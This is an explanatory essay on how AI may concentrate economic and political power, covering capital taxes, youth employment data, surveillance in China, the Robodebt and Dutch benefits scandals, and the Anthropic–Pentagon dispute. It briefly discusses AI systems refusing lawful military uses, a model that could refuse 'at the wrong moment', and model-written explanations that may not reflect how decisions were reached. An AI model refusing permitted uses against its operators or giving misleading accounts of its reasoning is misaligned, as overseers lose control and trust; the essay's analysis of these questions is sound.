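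A capital tax is also a poor way to save jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision to automate. If replacing a clerk adds £10,000 to profit, a 25% tax still leaves the firm £7,500 better off, so it replaces the clerk. A fixed charge of £12,000 on the software would exceed the gain, so the firm would keep the clerk. The result leaves open Albrecht's question of how much people save. Because the same tax may not both slow automation and share the proceeds, a government has to decide which it wants.

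### Other things to tax

The economist Tom Holden objected that governments should tax consumption and leave investment alone, because what matters is how much people consume. Trammell and Patel now accept that a consumption tax could also equalise incomes after tax, and that a flat one, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a simple automated economy. But they still object that rich people might delay spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and that a flat tax would let ownership go on concentrating, so it would do little about political power. Korinek and Lockwood's proposal shares this second weakness, though it may be acceptable while the economy still depends on investment and most people still have jobs.

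Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less, because people seem to care more about their own future spending than about what their heirs receive. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and top up small ones. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may stop dying, which would leave no inheritances to tax. That problem is in the distant future, so it would be an odd reason to reject the tax now.

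Land and other natural resources are especially good to tax because nobody can move them abroad or make fewer of them. But a tax can't take more than they earn, which for natural resources is about 5% of income. Urban land would add to this, although part of its value comes from being near other people and might shrink in an automated economy. Mowshowitz supports such taxes as an efficient source of revenue but agrees that they won't solve inequality.

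Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law requires of charitable foundations. This would stop the fortunes of the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else's, but Mowshowitz thinks it would cause enormous waste. The rich could also relabel investments, such as research funding, as spending.

### Sharing the ownership

Governments could give people capital instead of income, a policy economists call *universal basic capital*. Growiec and colleagues favour both this and a tax-funded basic income, while Bond and Kremens prefer the basic income. Imas worries that people who live on government payments will depend on whoever is in power, the same problem that Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. Shares are property, and politicians usually find it harder to take away property than to cut a payment.

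Somebody has to choose which shares to buy, and a fund that bought only Anthropic would be worth little if an unknown robotics company ended up with the profits. A broad index fund would be enough if AI turns out like electricity, with most of the gains going to the firms that use it, but not if a few privately held companies keep the gains. Trammell suggests that governments raise money through a broad tax and buy shares at the market price, which would avoid seizing whichever companies happen to be famous. Shares also take years to produce a useful income. For people who lose their jobs sooner, Imas mentions a *negative income tax*, which guarantees everyone a minimum income and takes more from people as they earn more.

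Some people would sell their shares and spend the money, and in a fully automated economy they could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments might have to limit how much of their capital people can spend. But shares that people are not free to sell are a weaker kind of property than Imas has in mind, and a government that sets the limit can also change it.

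## Jobs, wages and access so far

No economy yet runs without workers, so the evidence on whether AI sorts people into tiers comes from smaller changes, such as who gets a first office job and who can use the best models. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but they do show young people falling behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

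### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper divides occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could take on.

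Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The much-quoted 19% is the resulting shortfall relative to young workers in the other three groups (89 workers versus 110 for every 100 at the start). It does not mean that a fifth of young programmers lost their jobs, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

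On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm.

This gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. A drop in hiring fits the structural-harm argument, which involves a group that is hard to join, better than a wave of layoffs would.

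Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI rather than use it for help, a distinction drawn from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for that age group, about 4 points lower for people aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower for those over 40. There was no such decline in occupations where people mainly used Claude for help.

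Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, more readily than what people learn on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The age pattern is the researchers' best evidence that AI plays some part, because other possible causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce it.

### How solid is the 19%?

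Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. To test several other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The ranges here are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Range |
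|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education makes the most difference, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, employers may want fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and −9 is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

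During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations boomed relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points from its 2020 peak. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal can't explain.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey whose result is compatible with no gap. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in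 how the bureau weights its survey.

Separate Census Bureau records show a similar pattern. In Klement's *Graduating in the age of AI*, charts from the bureau's Lee Tucker show employment of 22-to-24-year-olds falling in the most exposed industries while older workers' employment held up. Tucker also found that some of these trends began in the pandemic. The decline is probably real, but the 19% figure may be too high for the country as a whole, and nobody knows how much of the decline is due to AI.

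### The case for remote work

The main rival explanation is that companies hire fewer juniors because people now work from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. A company then has to spend more of its senior staff's time on each junior and wait longer to recover its investment.

Researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to Fortune, the share of new hires going to juniors has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

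AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations, which makes their effects hard to separate. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom. Taken separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of around 5 points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar firms that hadn't.

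Brynjolfsson and his colleagues get a different answer from their payroll data. Bank tellers and receptionists can't easily work from home, but AI can do much of their work. Among jobs like these, employment of young workers still grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. The team also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and define juniors by job, while Brynjolfsson's team uses payrolls and defines them by age.

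The timing suggests that remote work was the original cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. So ChatGPT didn't start the decline, but AI could still have prolonged it. Deming thinks remote work and AI may be connected. In his newsletter essay, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could read.

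Lambert and Schindler see the importance of remote work as grounds for optimism, since better management could make juniors worth hiring again. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025 and don't rule out large effects of AI on employment. But if they are right about the cause, much of the best evidence that AI is shutting young people out of jobs instead reflects the effects of remote work.

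### Beyond the American payrolls

Findings from other countries are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found a decline in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, and a German one that found no statistically significant link after accounting for remote work and the recession. It also cites an International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. That would hurt office workers in general, without the age divide that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found.

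Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level work and say how likely the firm would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Some managers read that the tasks were standardised, and others that they required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI, on a five-point scale. A beginner's risk therefore depends on the job's tasks as well as on being a beginner.

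When asked before the experiment, the managers on average expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, of experienced people. Rost and Stephany had instead predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise. Managers at firms with falling revenue were more pessimistic, so some may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway because business was weak. All of these answers are also forecasts, and the managers faced no penalty for getting them wrong.

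### Where are the unemployed graduates?

If AI were keeping large numbers of young people out of work, unemployment among new graduates should be rising. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to check for such a rise. It compares the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment always rises in June, when many of them enter the job market.

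Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in the summer of 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* emphasises that the ordinary unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped searching. Fairlie and Wu therefore also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Their broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase in 2026.

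In June the unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.7% on the New York Fed's broader definition, which runs to age 27, compared with 4.1% for all workers, as KERA News reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Employ America, a research group, points out that recent graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

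Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the 19% gap. Someone who fails to get a job as a financial analyst may take one in a shop, and she then counts as employed in the survey. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor test of whether AI is leaving graduates with worse jobs, though it is a good test of whether AI is leaving them without work. Job quality matters more for the claim about tiers, and testing AI's effect on it would require data on what jobs graduates take and whether they later move to better ones.

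### Pay

So far wages have changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Average pay can rise because a firm stops hiring beginners and its remaining staff are older and better paid, so they also looked at people who stayed in the same firm. Pay grew somewhat more slowly for those in exposed jobs, but the gap was no worse for young workers. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure.

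Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler cite a less reassuring study by Azar and colleagues, in which average wages fell by 4.5% at exposed firms and starting wages for junior posts fell by 6.3%. That study relies on exposure, so its results may also reflect remote work. They also cite Danish research that linked surveys of actual AI use to official earnings records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

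Stable wages are good for people with jobs, but wage data leave out people who didn't get one. Wages may also fall later, because employers often find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut pay. Still, a general fall in the value of human work should eventually lower wages, and wages in these data haven't fallen.

### Who gains from an assistant

AI could also narrow the differences between workers. It did so in a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which an AI assistant helped novices most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) explains that the three researchers think the assistant worked partly by passing on the methods of the best staff.

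Otis and co-authors found the opposite in Kenya, where an AI adviser helped the stronger small-business owners and not the weaker ones. The task may explain the difference. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a customer's question, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. If so, AI will narrow gaps in work where it can supply the answer and widen them where the result depends on the user's judgement. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A newer model might give a struggling business better advice, or it might replace the support agent, so neither result is a reliable guide to what AI does today.

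A tool that helps novices most can still reduce the number of novices employed. If ten beginners each become 30% more productive, eight can do the work of ten. The firm will keep all ten only if lower costs bring in enough extra business or if it wants to do the work more thoroughly. Customer service may be an example. It is one of two exposed occupations that SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, uses to illustrate the fall in young people's employment. Older workers' employment in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. So AI may have helped beginners who had the job catch up with their colleagues while making the job harder to get.

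### Who gets the tools

Firms differ in whether they use AI at all. In September 2023 only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used it, according to Employ America. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Surveys of workers give a much higher figure, close to 50%, partly because people use AI at work without their employer having decided to adopt it.

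A few early users could have pulled ahead even if the average is low, but a low average doesn't show that they have. If the other 78% of firms can buy the same tools next year at a lower price, the early users have only a temporary lead. A lasting advantage would require something latecomers can't buy, such as years of private data or exclusive access to a model.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude use per person was far higher in richer countries than in poorer ones. This probably exaggerates the gap in overall AI use, because people in poorer countries may use cheaper rivals. But price is still an obstacle. A $20 monthly subscription is about 0.3% of income per person in the United States and roughly 9% in India. Free chatbots and open-weight models narrow the gap, though users still need a device, an internet connection and a model that works well in their language.

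AI companies limit access by customer and by use, as well as by price. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. It limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic has sold one model with two levels of safeguards, so customers with the same model may be able to do different things with it.

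A delay of a few days does not create tiers of users, but restrictions on dangerous functions might, whatever the safety case for them, if they lasted for years and membership of the trusted group depended on size or connections. A small security company outside the group would then have to compete with larger ones that could find software flaws much faster. The restrictions are recent and cover a narrow range of work, and open-weight models are not far behind. If outsiders had to wait longer for equivalent functions with each new model, that would be evidence of a lasting divide.

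### A gap or a tier

Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether those people are stuck where they are, because data from a single point in time show only who is ahead at that point.

The payroll data give a rough early indication of whether the harm to young workers lasts. Most people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now between 26 and 29. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 5 points and may be zero, compared with 18 points for the youngest group. So the older group seems to have suffered little lasting damage, but many of them found their first jobs before hiring fell furthest. People who left university in 2025 or 2026 will provide a better test when they reach their late twenties.

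Timing may also explain some of the present gap. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation. For the United States from 1978 onwards, it separates employment in existing firms and industries from employment in later entrants. If new jobs come largely from businesses that barely exist yet, early figures will look equally bad whether or not those jobs eventually appear.

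Missing out on a first job can lower someone's earnings for years, a kind of scarring that Lambert and Schindler warn about. This would be a serious harm even if only the graduates of a few unlucky years suffered it. It would create a lower tier if it happened to each new group of graduates except those with rich parents, who might be able to afford a year of searching or have relatives who could introduce them to employers. Researchers could test for this by linking young people's first jobs to their parents' tax records and checking whether family income had become a better predictor of who gets hired in exposed occupations.

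Economists usually measure mobility by ranking parents and their adult children by income, each on a scale from 1 to 100. If children whose parents ranked ten places higher used to rank three places higher on average, and now rank five places higher, mobility has fallen. A larger rise in regions or occupations with more AI would point to AI as a cause. Wealth data could be used to test the other part of the argument, that owners are getting richer relative to everyone else. The signs would be already-rich families receiving a growing share of capital income, fewer new fortunes among people who started with little, and fewer young workers able to save enough to buy shares.

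These data will take a long time to arrive. Incomes in people's early twenties are a poor guide to their later incomes, so researchers prefer to wait until people are in their thirties. Someone who was 22 in 2023 will turn 35 in 2036. Existing studies of mobility, including Schechtl and Torche's, describe people who grew up before generative AI.

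## Does AI let governments and firms escape accountability?

Researchers can already study how automation affects accountability, though they may have to wait until the 2030s to learn whether AI has reduced social mobility. Governments have used automated systems on their own citizens for more than a decade, and courts and official inquiries have examined some of the results. AI could make powerful people harder to hold to account by making it cheaper to watch their critics, by producing decisions that no official will explain or take responsibility for, and by replacing people who might have refused an order.

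### Watching people for less

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of around 16 million. Few governments could afford that. Facial-recognition software lets a few operators search a crowd for thousands of known faces, so a much smaller police force could keep watch on a government's critics.

It is hard to tell whether this helps rulers stay in power, because police buy such systems where they expect trouble. Places with more facial recognition may therefore have more protests, which could make it look as if the software causes them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gets round this problem using data from China. It compares 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with government purchasing records. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 contracts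 with facial-recognition companies.

Unrest led to more purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. A local slump might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so the economists also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether a prefecture has one too, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. The effect of unrest predicted by the weather was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

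They used the weather again to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from its standard error, that runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Surveillance cameras alone made no difference, but cameras and AI together cut the weather's effect on unrest by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that well-run local governments simply have more technology and fewer protests.

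The study's main weakness is that the amount of AI a police force buys, unlike the weather, is not random. A local government that bought a lot of software may also have found other ways to stop protests. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest or police hiring explained the result, and neither did. They don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before governments had language models that could read a whole population's messages.

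The study gives some support to the premise that the harms reinforce each other. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import such technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The importing countries' political institutions tended to get worse around the same time, though the timing alone doesn't show that the technology was responsible.

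### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made bad use of data the government already had, and involved no surveillance. People on welfare reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

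Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread her A$26,000 income evenly across the year and assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. It would then bill her for benefits she had been right to claim. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the official inquiry writes that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for many people without standard full-time hours. It was particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

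Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and sent debt notices to 526,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

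Complaints failed partly because people needed payslips from years earlier to prove the computer's calculations wrong. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Many people paid the alleged debts instead, some with loans or their retirement savings.

People who appealed could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies, but the scheme continued. The lower tier of the tribunal settled one person's debt at a time and did not publish its decisions. The department could accept each defeat without appealing and keep sending the same notices to everyone else. The commission also heard evidence that officials had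 ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

### The Dutch benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later. For years it applied the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often a five-figure sum. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they usually also refused her a payment plan.

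From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for risk and choose which ones officials should check. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Investigators also targeted whole groups. In the case that exposed the affair, they stopped payments to about 300 families from 2014 because they suspected the agency that arranged the families' childcare.

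Officials were slow to answer the families' objections and withheld documents. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate the parents, but it didn't follow her advice. Going to court helped little, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

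In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, with compensation of at least €30,000 each.

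### What AI would add

Both schemes used simple automation. Robodebt's central calculation was a single arithmetic division. The Dutch model was trained on past applications, but it was used only to select whom to check, and the rule that ruined families came from people's interpretation of a statute. Both are therefore administrative failures, and they are clearer evidence of the kind of harm AI could enlarge than of harm AI has already caused.

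A more capable system could investigate more of people's lives. Robodebt could only compare two numbers, but a language model could read bank statements, letters and social media posts and find grounds for suspicion that no official had thought of. Its decisions would also be harder to contest. An expert could explain in a paragraph what was wrong with dividing annual income by 26, but nobody can do that for a model with billions of parameters. The model can write a fluent letter explaining its decision, but the letter may not describe how it reached that decision.

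Better AI could also have prevented much of the harm. It might have noticed that the student had worked for only half the year. A more accurate system would wrong fewer people, but those people might find it harder to get help. Robodebt became a national scandal partly because it affected so many people. If a system that was nearly always right had wronged only 400, they would have had more trouble persuading anyone that it was wrong about them.

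Companies have tried to avoid responsibility in similar ways, with mixed success. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence although the sentencing judge had seen a risk score whose formula the vendor kept as a trade secret. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Secrecy therefore seems to be a more effective defence than blaming the computer.

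### People who can refuse

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so governments have nothing to support them but opinion. A ruler needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to arrest opponents and audit tax returns, and they may refuse.

Leaders of governments and firms would have fewer people to persuade if software did the work that people can now refuse to do or protest against. In August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1972, the White House gave the head of the American tax service a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in his safe. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest.

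A small calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose an illegal project needs *n* people and each of them, independently, has a probability *p* of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 95% for a project with 300 staff and about 10% for one with 10. Real people do not act independently, since they watch what their colleagues do. A leader would also pick the ten most loyal, which makes automation more worrying than the formula implies. A strike, by contrast, needs many people to act together, so automation might weaken it well before the staff had shrunk to ten.

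*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that states will need fewer soldiers and officials, and *AI-tocracy* reports some early evidence of this. Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs. But desk officers can still leak information, and a drop in hiring doesn't mean that a department can do without people.

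The argument from refusal is weakened by the fact that people often obey. Robodebt had plenty of staff, some of whom raised concerns, and it still ran for more than four years. Refusal can also undermine accountability, as when a police force ignores a court order or an official sabotages an elected government's policy. Losing people who can refuse would still be serious in the rare cases, such as Moscow in 1991, when no other check was working.

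### Anthropic and the Pentagon

As machines replace staff, more of the power to refuse may pass to the companies that supply the machines. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested that power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding each time. In autumn 2025 the department demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

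Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei, its chief executive, offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors and none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

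Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces both men's statements. Hegseth presented his decision as a defence of accountability, writing that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

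Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, though her order (Lin, 2026) left the department free to change supplier. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify.

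The other court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the cases involved different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that its intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

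The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

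### What a supplier's refusal is worth

The dispute was about what a contract would permit, so it isn't evidence that the department carried out or planned mass surveillance. It does show how weak a supplier's refusal can be. Unlike a soldier, who knows what he has been ordered to do, Anthropic couldn't see directly how the department used Claude. It also had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it could refuse a use only in advance, in the contract.

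Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. Rivalry between AI developers protects customers, and the customer here was the government, which can buy from another developer if one refuses. A refusal therefore achieves little unless most of the leading developers join in. Their employees may have more influence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

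Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that its refusal might also cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A large developer might survive that loss, but a small one would probably give in. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

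The government's side has a serious argument about accountability. The America First Policy Institute objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Nobody elected Amodei, and people who worry about unaccountable AI companies should be uneasy about one that decides what an army may do. But this argument supports changing supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with and both courts allowed, rather than punishing the company for its public criticism. It also depends on the uses being lawful, and Anthropic's complaint was that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Congress has more authority than either the company or the department to settle which uses of AI for surveillance should be lawful.

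The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more in the long run than the outcome for Anthropic. If AI replaces people who could refuse unlawful or abusive orders, one response is to build AI systems that refuse them too. But if the decision stands, training a model to do this could itself make its supplier a supply chain risk. The judges' worry was reasonable, because an army needs to know what its tools will do, and a model that refused at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed. One judge called Claude "a fundamental black box". Congress was considering a narrower rule in July, in a defence bill that would ban designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a court hearing.

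### How the schemes ended

Robodebt and the Dutch scheme both ended, which is good evidence against the claim that automation lets officials escape accountability. An Australian federal court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. Automation even helped in one respect, because the system applied the same method to everyone, so a ruling against that method undermined hundreds of thousands of debts at once. Lawyers would have had to challenge the individual mistakes of hundreds of officials separately.

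But it took more than four years in Australia and longer in the Netherlands, and some of the harm was irreversible. Australia's royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The penalties for those in charge were also uncertain. Australia held the commission only after a change of government, because the winning party had promised one. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later.

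Automated decisions also leave records that human ones may not. The Dutch data protection authority could show that nationality was a factor because it was an input to the model. An official who distrusted foreigners would probably not have recorded that distrust. An investigator can also change one fact, such as the applicant's nationality, and rerun the model to see whether the score changes.

However, records of a model's inputs and outputs don't show who knew it was wrong. The Australian inquiry into Robodebt depended on people for that kind of evidence. It received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If AI had replaced the officials who raised doubts about Robodebt, the inquiry would have had fewer emails to find and fewer people to question.

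Records are useful only to those who can see them. The Pentagon's version of Claude scores each prompt for risk and stores the scores, but Anthropic cannot see them. If the department misused the model, there might be evidence, but a court or congressional committee would have to know enough to ask for it.

AI could also help people challenge decisions made about them. A chatbot can explain a debt notice in plain language, check the arithmetic and draft an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. This might have made a large difference to Robodebt, where people who appealed could win but were too few to force the department to stop.

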